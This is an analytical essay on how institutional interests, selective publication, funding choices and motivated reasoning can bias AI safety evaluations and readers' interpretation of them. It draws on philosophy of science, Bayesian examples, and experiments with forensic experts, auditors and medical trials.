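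The amount of evidence needed also depends on the starting probability. Kaivanto and Steel take an estimate from 1971 that a needless diagnosis of tuberculosis is 1/400 as bad as a missed one, which puts the threshold for diagnosis at about 0.25%. In the United States about 0.05% of people had the disease, so a doctor needed a clearly positive test. The best cut-off for a test of modest accuracy would wrongly flag 1.6% of healthy people. In Lusaka province in Zambia 0.87% of people had the disease, so an average person was over the threshold before taking any test, and the best cut-off would flag 78% of healthy people. Evaluators with the same interests can likewise demand very different evidence if they start with different beliefs about how common dangerous models are.

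### Whose costs count

The tuberculosis estimate came from questions about the value of a correct diagnosis to the patient and to society, and about the doctor's reputation, self-esteem and fee. Kaivanto and Steel leave open which of these belong in the calculation. Which losses an AI company counts can change its verdict on a model. Suppose that if the company withholds a harmless model, it loses 9 in sales and would-be users lose 1. If it releases a dangerous model, it loses 6 through lawsuits and lost trust, and everyone else suffers 84 in harm. The company's threshold for withholding the model is $9/(9+6) = 0.6$ if it counts only its own losses, and $10/(10+90) = 0.1$ if it counts everyone's. At a 0.3 probability that the model is dangerous, releasing it is better for the company than withholding it, but worse for the public.

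Officials can instead be too cautious. Voters may blame a regulator for a disaster but not for delaying a useful product. If a miss is 19 times as bad for the regulator as a false alarm, it will judge a system dangerous once the probability of danger exceeds 0.05, even if the best threshold for the public is much higher.

Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise policymakers cannot avoid value judgements. The argument rests partly on the difference between private and public decisions. A firm that risks only its own money can reasonably judge a decision by its own costs. A claim that a model is safe to release is closer to public advice, because other people bear most of the harm if it is wrong. It therefore seems fair to judge the claim by the consequences for everyone, though people can disagree about how serious those are.

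Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applied Rudner's argument to research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. A false alarm leads to overregulation, which burdens industry, and a miss leads to underregulation, which harms public health. Douglas finds it implausible to care about only one of these consequences. The paper ends by noting that "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" is still a bad argument, since values only help set the threshold and are not evidence about the danger.

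An interest might raise the level of danger a company accepts from 0.1 to 0.6 while leaving its estimate of the danger at 0.3. If the interest instead lowers the estimate from 0.3 to 0.05, it has biased a belief. Either change could lead to a verdict of "safe enough", so the verdict alone doesn't show which occurred. If the company publishes its estimate, outsiders can infer how it weighs false alarms against misses. A company that reports 0.3 and releases the model is acting as if a false alarm is at least 3/7 as bad as a miss. Kaivanto and Steel caution that values inferred this way would justify the choice but may not have motivated it.

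### Reporting probabilities instead of verdicts

Evaluators could avoid much of this by reporting a probability and leaving the decision to others. Jeffrey made this objection to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). Tests may show that a batch of polio vaccine is very probably free of live virus, and that probability may be high enough for vaccinating monkeys but not children. The seriousness of an error depends on how the vaccine is used, which the hypothesis doesn't specify. Similarly, a mistaken conclusion from an evaluation would have different consequences for the company, its customers and a government, and each can apply its own threshold to the same reported probability of 0.3.

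Douglas's answer is that scientists make choices with consequences long before anyone calculates a probability. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin for two years. Pathologists later classified the same slides of liver tissue twice more. Douglas gives the number of female rats with liver tumours according to each classification, here for the controls and the middle dose:

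| Classification | Controls | Middle dose | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Chemical, 1978 | 9 of 86 (10%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 30 points |
| For the US Environmental Protection Agency, 1980 | 16 of 86 (19%) | 27 of 50 (54%) | 35 points |
| For the paper industry, 1990 | 2 of 86 (2%) | 9 of 50 (18%) | 16 points |

All three classifications gave a statistically significant increase, but the largest was about twice the smallest, and Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the third. An explanation based on institutional interests would predict this order, but the order is weak evidence for it because the 1990 team used a new classification system that pathologists had developed in the meantime. Even with the new system, the team's seven members disagreed and decided by majority vote. They also could not be fully blind to the dose, because slides from the two higher doses showed other liver damage.

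The next choice was how to interpret the result at the lowest dose, where the rats had no significant increase in tumours. The dose might have been safe, or 50 rats might have been too few to show an effect. If the dose gave cancer to one rat in a hundred, a group of 50 would contain no such case about 60% of the time ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$). Douglas reports that countries that assumed a safe dose set limits about 100 times higher than those that did not.

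Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, reply that fallible judgements need not be value judgements. They argue that scientists can resolve such disagreements by epistemic standards, and that bringing in social values invites wishful thinking and makes agreement harder. They also separate whether evidence suffices in science from the practical decision to act on it. The threshold formula still applies to releasing a model, which is a practical decision. But reporting a probability keeps the evaluator's own costs out of the result only if those costs did not affect how the evaluator classified borderline cases, such as a transcript that one grader calls deceptive and another calls confused. Readers can check this only if they can see those classifications.

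### One clean run out of five

Suppose that a model has a 0.2 probability of being dangerous before anyone tests it. A test raises an alarm with probability 0.5 if the model is dangerous and 0.1 if it isn't, so a clean run has a probability of 0.5 or 0.9. If a company runs the test once, and would have published the result either way, Bayes' rule gives the probability of danger after a clean run:

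$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.10}{0.82} \approx 0.12$$

Now suppose that the company runs the test five times and publishes one clean run if it has any. A reader who knows this learns only that the five runs were not all alarms. If the runs are independent, that has a probability of $1 - 0.5^5 \approx 0.969$ for a dangerous model and $1 - 0.1^5 = 0.99999$ for a safe one, so the probability of danger is

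$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.969}{0.2 \times 0.969 + 0.8 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.195$$

The selected run is almost worthless, because nearly any model would have produced one. A reader who mistakes it for an honest single run will believe 0.12 instead of 0.195, and with a threshold of 0.15 that mistake changes the decision. The unpublished runs could matter far more. If they were all clean too, the probability would be about 0.01, and if they were all alarms, it would be about 0.99. The published run is accurate in both cases. (Repeated runs of a real test often share the same flaws, so five clean runs would usually be less reassuring than this.)

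Critics can also select which results to publish. If a critic runs a test once and reports the result either way, an alarm raises the probability of danger from 0.2 to 0.56. If the critic runs it five times and publishes any alarm, a safe model will produce at least one 41% of the time, and a published alarm raises the probability only to 0.37. With twenty runs, it rises only to 0.22. A transcript of a model behaving badly is therefore weak evidence about its usual behaviour unless readers know how many attempts it took. Capability evaluations are different, because a single genuine success can show that a model is able to do something.

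### Sharing only the favourable studies

The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway documented how American tobacco companies fought the evidence that smoking causes cancer. In 1954 the industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research, much of it produced outside the industry. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a model to test whether such a strategy could work without false data.

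In one model, scientists compare two options. Option A succeeds half the time, and everyone knows this. Option B succeeds slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists don't know whether it is better or worse than A. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, those who favour B try it a fixed number of times, share the results with their neighbours in a network and update by Bayes' rule. Policymakers start out sceptical of B, run no studies and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees all the studies and passes on to the policymakers only those in which B did badly.

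There are plenty of these. With a 55% success rate and ten trials per study, B succeeds fewer than five times in about 26% of honest studies, so twenty scientists testing B supply the propagandist with about five studies per round. Weatherall and colleagues describe the average change in a policymaker's belief in B as a tug of war:

$$B_{t+1} = Y_P \times Y_S \times B_t$$

The scientists' factor $Y_S$ is always above 1 and the propagandist's factor $Y_P$ is always below 1. If their product is below 1, belief in the better option falls. In many simulations, the scientists became nearly certain of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. Without the propagandist, the policymakers' beliefs were accurate.

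Policymakers did better when they consulted more scientists, when B was much better than A, and when studies were large. With 1,000 trials per study instead of ten, fewer than one honest study in a thousand would favour the worse option, and the propagandist would have almost nothing to share. Adding scientists often left policymakers worse off if they still consulted the same number, because the extra studies gave the propagandist more to choose from. A long scientific debate also helped the propagandist whenever the propagandist was winning.

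Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a propagandist who pays for studies and publishes only the favourable ones. The best strategy was to make each study as small as possible. With enough money for 1,000 trials, a propagandist can run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish the roughly 450 in which B failed, whereas a single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly favour B. Sharing other people's studies was often more effective, and was also cheaper and harder to detect. In another version, a journalist with no stake reported one study from each side every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but more slowly than if the journalist had picked two studies at random.

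These results depend on the assumption that policymakers apply Bayes' rule to each study but treat the propagandist's studies as if nobody had selected them. In the main version, policymakers may also count a study twice if a scientist reports it too. Removing the double counting weakened the propagandist, but the overall pattern stayed the same. Readers who allowed for the selection would be much harder to mislead, like the reader who knew about the five runs. Weatherall and colleagues suggest studying this kind of adjustment in further work, and warn that some sensible-looking rules for handling unreliable sources can leave a community permanently polarised.

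### Funding researchers whose methods suit the funder

A funder can also influence a field without hiding any results. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) begins with drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. A group around Bernard Lown at Harvard measured whether patients survived, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the second approach, and it became standard. When Winkle began to find deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large trial found that the drugs made patients more likely to die, and by one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people or more.

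Morganroth held the same views before he took industry money, so the money cannot explain why he held them, but it does help explain why they spread. Holman and Bruner's model isolates this effect by assuming that funding never changes researchers' beliefs or methods. In the model, twenty researchers compare an option that succeeds 50% of the time with one that succeeds 45% of the time. Each researcher's method gives each option its own success rate, drawn from a bell curve around the true rate, so some methods make the worse option look better. Researchers initially run between 50 and 100 trials per round. Occasionally one leaves, and the replacement copies the method of an existing researcher, chosen with probability proportional to that researcher's output.

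In the model, a company pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method makes its product look better by more than a set margin. A researcher who runs 75 trials in a community where everyone else does the same has a 5% chance of training the next newcomer. With 100 extra trials, the chance rises to 11%, and the larger output also has more effect on colleagues' beliefs. In the simulations, even modest funding made the community less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding reduced the likelihood further. When all the researchers used the same method, the company had nobody to favour and the effect disappeared.

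Holman and Bruner also added to their model a public agency that supports every researcher above a certain level of output. This made the bias worse, because industry money helped the favoured researchers to qualify. For example, a researcher who would run 70 trials alone but 90 with a company's help meets a threshold of 75 only because of the company. When the agency did not count industry-funded trials toward output, its support made the community more accurate.

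An AI developer could have a similar effect by giving more access or money to third-party evaluators whose methods tend to find few problems. But neither model contains data about AI, so neither can show that developers do this or that they choose which runs to publish. Weatherall and colleagues accept that modelling alone cannot establish that propaganda delayed action on smoking, and they rely on the historical record for that. The equivalent for AI would be records of how often a company ran a test and which evaluators it hired or dropped.

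### How far to discount an interested source

A reader who distrusts a source should ask how likely it was to publish this report if the model is dangerous, and how likely if it isn't. Suppose the reader doesn't know whether a company reports a single run honestly or picks a clean run out of five. If the two policies are equally likely, the company would publish a clean run with probability $(0.5 + 0.969)/2 \approx 0.73$ for a dangerous model and about 0.95 for a safe one. That makes the probability of danger about 0.16. The same calculation for other levels of distrust, again starting from 0.2, gives:

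| Probability that the company selects | Danger after a published clean run | Danger after a published alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.195 | above 0.99 |

After a clean run, a more distrustful reader ends up closer to 0.2, but never above it. The objection "they would say that" is therefore a reason to ignore an interested party's reassurance, but not to believe the opposite.

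The discount applies only to reports that serve the company's interest. A company that selects its runs would publish an alarm only if all five runs had raised one, so a published alarm deserves at least as much weight as one from an honest source. It is also evidence that the company reports honestly. If honesty and selection seemed equally likely beforehand, one published alarm raises the probability of honesty to 0.97. A company could exploit this by admitting a minor problem to make its reassurances about larger ones more credible, so an admission should earn trust only if it substantially harms the company's interests. An alarming capability result may not, since it can advertise the model.

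Readers who discount studies based only on who paid for them will miss much of the bias in these models. Weatherall and colleagues' propagandist can rely entirely on independent studies. In Holman and Bruner's model, the funded researchers would have reached the same results without the money, so finding the bias requires examining their method and why so many people use it.

### What silence reveals

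Readers can draw conclusions when a company could publish a result but doesn't. Suppose five companies have test results graded from 1 (worst) to 5, one at each grade, and readers can verify any grade a company publishes. If nobody publishes, readers assume the average of 3, so the companies with grades 4 and 5 gain by publishing. The companies that haven't published now average 2, which gives the company with a 3 a reason to publish, and then the company with a 2 does the same. Only the worst company stays silent, and readers know its grade is 1.

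Readers' suspicion of silence can push companies to publish even unfavourable results, if publishing takes little money or effort. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this idea in a laboratory game in which one player could reveal private information to another. Players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. Readers of AI safety reports may get little such feedback, because they seldom learn what a silent company had found.

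To interpret silence, readers also need to know that there were findings to publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers an agreement that would let a developer block publication of an evaluator's findings but would still tell the public the purpose and dates of the review. If the developer was free to publish and chose not to, that choice is evidence. Suppose that developers block the findings 90% of the time if a model is dangerous and 30% of the time if it isn't, since harmless results can also contain confidential details. Silence after a known review then raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 43%. If only half of all models are reviewed and the public doesn't know which, silence raises it only to 27%.

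## Experiments on experts who have a side

A funder can slant a field by choosing which honest researchers to fund, so a link between interests and conclusions doesn't show that anyone misjudged the evidence. Psychologists have tested whether having a side also changes people's judgement. They call this motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence in a way that favours the conclusion they want, usually without noticing. The most informative experiments assign people to sides at random, because people who choose their own side may have agreed with it already.

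### Forensic experts who scored the same files

In some American states, courts can confine sex offenders after their prison sentences if experts judge them likely to offend again, and each side can hire its own expert. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score case files and deceived them about who wanted the scores. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the experts first took free training in two standard instruments and, three weeks later, each met a lawyer for 15 minutes. The lawyer told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. All the experts then scored the same offenders.

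One instrument, the PCL-R, measures psychopathic traits on a scale up to 40 and calls for judgements such as whether a person is superficially charming. On each of the three main cases, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores about three points higher than the defence's experts did. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. When the researchers compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary measurement error would produce such a gap in fewer than 3%.

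The other instrument, the Static-99R, relies more on recorded facts and less on the scorer's judgment. The sides differed less on it, and *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013) reports a statistically significant difference in only one of four cases. The same article reports that, for one offender, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores from about 12 to 35 and the defence's from about 17 to 34. Because the scores overlapped so much, an expert's side was a poor guide to any single score, even though it affected the average.

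The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show which side's scores shifted. In his prosecution role, the lawyer also said that the offenders his office brought to trial were more likely than others to reoffend. An expert who believed him had a reason to expect high scores before opening a file, so part of the gap may reflect trust in the lawyer's information instead of loyalty to his side. Experts in real cases are probably swayed more, since they may work with a lawyer for months and choose whom to interview.

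Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, report that the experts knew about allegiance in general but often failed to recognise it in themselves. Publicly employed experts thought private practitioners were the vulnerable ones, and older and younger experts each suspected the other group.

Random assignment rules out the possibility that lawyers picked sympathetic experts, but selection also happens outside such experiments. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists and found that those more opposed to the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence in capital cases. Opposing experts in a real courtroom may therefore disagree partly because of beliefs they already held and partly because their views shifted after they were hired.

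Later attempts to produce allegiance in the laboratory have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous case of alleged child abuse. Each participant received a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, and then rated the credibility of the allegation from 0 to 100. Ratings averaged about 20 among participants with a letter from the defence, 27 with one from the victim's lawyer and 28 with one from the court. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.060). The letters did have a small effect on which evidence participants called most important (p = 0.047). The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but the study could easily have missed a small one. Otzipka and Volbert also report that two earlier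 teams had used identical letters from opposing sides, and only one of them induced allegiance.

### Auditors and advisers

Auditors have a more lasting conflict of interest, because the companies whose accounts they check also pay them. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five problems that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The company's auditors approved its accounts 29% of the time and the investor's auditors 21% (p = 0.037), a gap of roughly 0.37 standard deviations. The company's auditors also leaned towards the company when working out their own figures, but that difference was not statistically significant.

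An effect of eight percentage points on hypothetical problems is modest, but only a line in a questionnaire gave the auditors a side, and they had good reason to be careful. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice.

Moore and colleagues then tested whether people can set aside a partisan role when it pays to do so. They put 112 members of the public in groups of four, each made up of the buyer and seller of an invented company and an adviser for each. After reporting to their clients, the advisers gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value. They earned a bonus if the estimate was within $3 million of $14 million, the value a panel of accounting and finance professors had chosen. On average, sellers' advisers privately estimated $17.6 million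 and buyers' advisers $9.8 million.

The advisers knew that their role had influenced them, but not by how much. Sellers' advisers thought it had raised their estimates by $0.9 million, and buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by $0.1 million. A second experiment with another 112 people found a smaller gap, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. The clients never saw these private estimates, and the bonus rewarded accuracy, so the advisers probably believed what they wrote. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) had earlier proposed a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

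Moore and colleagues expected the bias to grow with the money at stake, but it did not differ significantly between advisers on a fixed fee, advisers who shared in the client's gains and advisers who hoped for more work. This is weak evidence that money does not increase the bias, because only 56 of the 112 participants were advisers, about nine for each combination of side and payment scheme, and they could earn only a few dollars. A field trial of pollution auditors in India suggests that financial arrangements may matter more in real markets.

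### Partisans reading mixed evidence

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper ran the best-known experiment on people who already have a side. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, describe it in detail. In 1979 the three psychologists surveyed 151 Stanford students and chose 48, half of them firmly in favour of the death penalty and half firmly against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they don't. One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the psychologists varied which method went with which finding. The students then rated how well each study had been done, from −8 to 8:

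| Finding of the study | Supporters' average rating | Opponents' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Executions deter murder | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Executions do not deter murder | −1.6 | −0.3 |

After reading both studies, supporters said they had become 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become 1.7 points more hostile to it. When they had seen only a study's result, both groups reported moving towards that result. They diverged only after reading about the methods and critics' objections, which gave each group arguments against the result it disliked. A long system card full of methods and caveats may give its readers similar material.

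The uneven ratings have held up much better than the polarisation. When Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure with 118 people online, supporters rated the congenial study 3.2 points higher than the other one, and opponents 2.8 points higher. But the original evidence for polarisation came from an experiment that had no control group and relied on people's own reports of how far their opinions had moved. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people different mixtures of studies, opinions moved towards the evidence. Each study against deterrence, for instance, lowered conservatives' belief in it by about half a point on a seven-point scale. People can evidently rate an unwelcome study lower and still learn from it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, similarly found that mixed evidence sometimes makes people more extreme, but not often.

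*At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between people's politics and their judgement of otherwise similar information. The correlation was nearly the same for liberals and conservatives.

Dan Kahan and colleagues asked whether skill with numbers protects people from this bias. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), they showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented trial of a skin cream:

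| | Rash improved | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Kahan's team showed some participants figures on whether a cream worked. The cream looks effective if you go by the largest number, but 75% of the people who used it improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime figures for cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The team swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the correct answer favoured gun control in some cases and counted against it in others. Among the most numerate people, those whose politics fitted the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it, compared with 25 points among the less numerate. Kahan argues that numerate people accept a first impression that suits them and do the arithmetic when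 it doesn't.

Later studies don't support the idea that numeracy generally makes motivated reasoning worse. This matters for AI evaluation because its practitioners are very numerate. Lind and colleagues, in *Motivated Reasoning When Assessing the Effects of Refugee Intake* (2018), gave 1,015 Swedes similar tables about refugees and crime. Nationally and globally minded people differed by 18 to 20 percentage points in how often they got the answer right, but the bias was weaker among the more numerate. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample. Technical skill may not remove the bias, but there is little reason to think it makes it worse.

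### Different beliefs without different wishes

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand raised a more basic objection in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020). Experiments on partisans usually randomize the evidence people see but not their politics, and people with different politics also hold different beliefs about the facts. Someone with good grounds for a belief should be suspicious of a study that contradicts it, as a physicist would be of a report of perpetual motion. Different prior beliefs can therefore lead people to rate the same evidence differently even if nobody wants a particular conclusion.

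Suppose two people read a study of whether an AI model tends to deceive its users. One starts out 90% sure that it does and the other 90% sure that it doesn't. Both think that 70% of such studies are sound, that a sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and that an unsound one is no better than a coin toss. The study reports deception. For the first reader, a sound study had a probability of $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ of reporting this, so the probability that the study is sound is

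$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.82}{0.7 \times 0.82 + 0.3 \times 0.5} \approx 0.79$$

For the second reader, the 0.82 becomes 0.18, and the answer is 0.46. The two readers rate the same study very differently, and neither has anything to gain. If an equally good study then reports no deception, the two results cancel out and both readers return to their starting beliefs. Guess and Coppock found a similar combination of uneven ratings and no polarisation. *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* (Benoît and Dubra, 2016) goes further and argues that even polarisation is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence.

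The objection is serious for the experiments on the death penalty and handguns, but much less so for those on forensic experts and auditors. The latter assigned participants to sides at random, so the two sides began with the same beliefs on average, apart from anything they learned from the lawyer or client. Moore and colleagues partly addressed that exception by controlling for the valuations clients had announced, and found that the advisers' side still affected their private estimates.

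People in disputes about AI models usually start with opposing beliefs, as the participants in the death penalty experiment did. If a company's safety researcher and an outside critic disagree about a transcript, they probably disagreed about the company's models before they read it, and that may be enough to explain the dispute. Motivated reasoning could have produced their earlier beliefs, for example over years in a job that rewards one view, but comparing their ratings of a single transcript cannot show whether it did.

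### Many teams with the same data

Analysts make many choices before they have a result to interpret, and their preferences could influence these too. In *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Of the teams' 1,253 estimates, about 25% were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive and the rest showed no clear effect. The analytical choices the organisers could identify explained less than 5% of the variation, and the researchers' expertise and prior beliefs explained very little of it.

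People have cited this result as evidence that data can be made to support anything. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) replied that nearly all the estimates were small. Two teams could disagree about whether the effect was statistically significant while agreeing that immigration made little difference.

George Borjas and Nate Breznau reanalysed the same experiment in *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2024). Before the researchers began, 158 of them had answered a survey about their views on immigration policy. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it had more positive effects on support for social programmes, and teams that opposed it tended to find more negative ones. The difference came from how the teams built their statistical models. Other participants who scored the teams' methods gave lower marks to those of teams with strong views in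 either direction.

This looks like interests influencing the analysis itself, but it is weaker evidence than the experiments with random assignment. The researchers' ideology was not assigned, so it may be a proxy for different beliefs about immigration or different training. Few of the researchers opposed immigration, so the estimate for that side depends on a handful of teams. The earlier paper, led by Breznau, also found only a negligible role for prior beliefs. The two papers used somewhat different measures and methods, so they don't flatly contradict each other, but the link needs to be tested in new data because it depends on how researchers look for it.

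A vague question can also make analysts seem to disagree. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not, and the analysts' prior beliefs did not explain the difference. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) reanalysed the project and argued that much of the spread arose because teams interpreted the question differently. Some tested whether referees discriminate, and others tested whether skin tone and red cards are correlated for any reason. "Does this model scheme?" is at least as vague, so two evaluators who give different answers may have tested different things.

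### Physicians who distrusted industry funding

Readers' suspicion of interests can also distort their judgement. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues sent American physicians short summaries of trials of three invented drugs, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health (a government agency) or mentioned no funder.

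The physicians' odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a highly rigorous trial as after a moderately rigorous one. But the odds were 0.52 times as high when a company had paid for the trial as when the government agency had. If half of physicians were willing to prescribe a drug after a government-funded trial, about a third would be willing after the same trial with company funding. The physicians also rated a trial as less rigorous when a company had funded it, although the summary described the same methods.

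It is reasonable to discount industry-funded studies somewhat, because they reach favourable conclusions more often than others, and a physician reading a summary of one good trial can't tell how many bad results the company left unpublished. However, the physicians in the study discounted the most rigorous trials about as much as the weakest. Good methods limit how much a funder can influence a trial, so one would expect the discount to shrink as rigour improves. If it doesn't, patients may miss out on drugs that work, and companies have less reason to pay for careful trials. The study measured stated intentions about imaginary drugs, and only about half of the physicians contacted took part, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain.

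The same could happen to AI companies' safety reports. If readers discount a report with full transcripts and outside checks as heavily as they would a press release, the company gains little credibility from the extra work, and readers lose good evidence.

### What carries over to AI evaluators

The participants in these experiments were lawyers' experts, auditors, physicians, social scientists and members of the public. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) call for research on how biases, conflicts of interest and working conditions affect the judgement of AI evaluators, and suggest building on the research on auditors. They think disclosure and recusal can handle financial conflicts, but that political and ideological ones are harder to identify.

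In the forensic experiment, an expert's side mattered more on the instrument that left more to the scorer's judgement. This suggests that an evaluator's side should matter more in deciding whether a transcript shows deception or confusion than in marking answers to a virology test, because the first task is closer to judging superficial charm than to counting convictions. Deciding what the virology score means for public safety also leaves a lot of room for judgement.

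Moore and colleagues had advisers argue for a client and then give a private estimate. Company staff who help to launch a model and then assess its risks are in a similar position, and so are campaigners who publicly warn about a model before its test results appear. The experiment suggests that asking or even paying either group to be impartial would not fully undo the effect of having argued for one side.

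Other differences make the comparison less certain. The forensic experts and auditors worked alone, whereas evaluators usually work in teams, where colleagues might catch a slanted judgement or share it. An evaluator may also deal with a company for months instead of 15 minutes. Kalkar and colleagues describe a market in which the leading companies largely control who tests their models, what the testers can see and what becomes public. Such control probably puts more pressure on evaluators than a lawyer's hint about future work puts on an expert, but evaluators also have reputations for independence to protect.

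A direct test would be simple to design. Researchers could give evaluators the same transcripts and tell a third of them that the developer had commissioned the review, a third that a regulator had, and a third nothing. They would need to record the evaluators' beliefs about the model beforehand and avoid telling the groups anything else that bears on its safety. Finding enough participants would be harder. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about $16/d^2$ people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations. Detecting a gap as large as the biggest one among the forensic experts would take 22 people per group, but detecting one the size of the auditors' would take about 117, which could be a large share of the people who do this work. An experiment on readers of safety reports would be easier, since it could recruit from a much larger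 population and would need only one report with different organisations named as its author.

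## Studies of published findings in medicine and AI

Researchers can also look for bias outside the laboratory by comparing what authors with and without a financial stake have published. These comparisons can reveal a funding effect, which is a statistical link between who pays for a study and what it finds or concludes. Most of the evidence for funding effects comes from medicine. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that hundreds of these comparisons have been published since the mid-1990s. Medicine suits the method because most clinical trial reports name their funders, and trials of similar treatments are often alike enough to combine.

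### Results and conclusions of industry-funded trials

Cochrane is an international network that reviews medical evidence. For Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues gathered 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by funder. They separated what the studies found from what their authors concluded:

| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry against other funding | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
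|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if half of non-industry studies found that a product worked, about 64% of industry studies would. For favourable conclusions, the figure would be 67%. The estimate for harms is the most comparable to an AI safety evaluation, but it is too uncertain to be much use. Industry studies might report reassuring results on harms anywhere from a third less often than other studies to almost three times as often.

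Companies abandon many drugs that do badly in early tests, so the ones that reach large trials may be better. That could explain why industry studies have more favourable results and conclusions, but not why their conclusions match their own results less often. If conclusions and results agreed in 90% of other studies, they would agree in about 75% of industry studies. This comparison comes closest to measuring biased interpretation, though it is based on just six papers.

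Careless methods don't seem to be the cause. The Cochrane review found no difference between industry and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report, and industry studies more often had adequate blinding (keeping people unaware of who received which treatment). But a study can pass the standard checks for bias even if its funder chose a weak rival treatment for the comparison or left a disappointing trial unpublished.

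The review's searches ended in 2015, and *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), a journal version, reached the same conclusions. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* has newer figures for trials with some industry money. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92%) and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). The risk ratio is 1.15, smaller than Cochrane's 1.27, although the odds ratio is 2.9. The comparison includes no trials without industry money, and the most cited trials are probably more successful than other trials.

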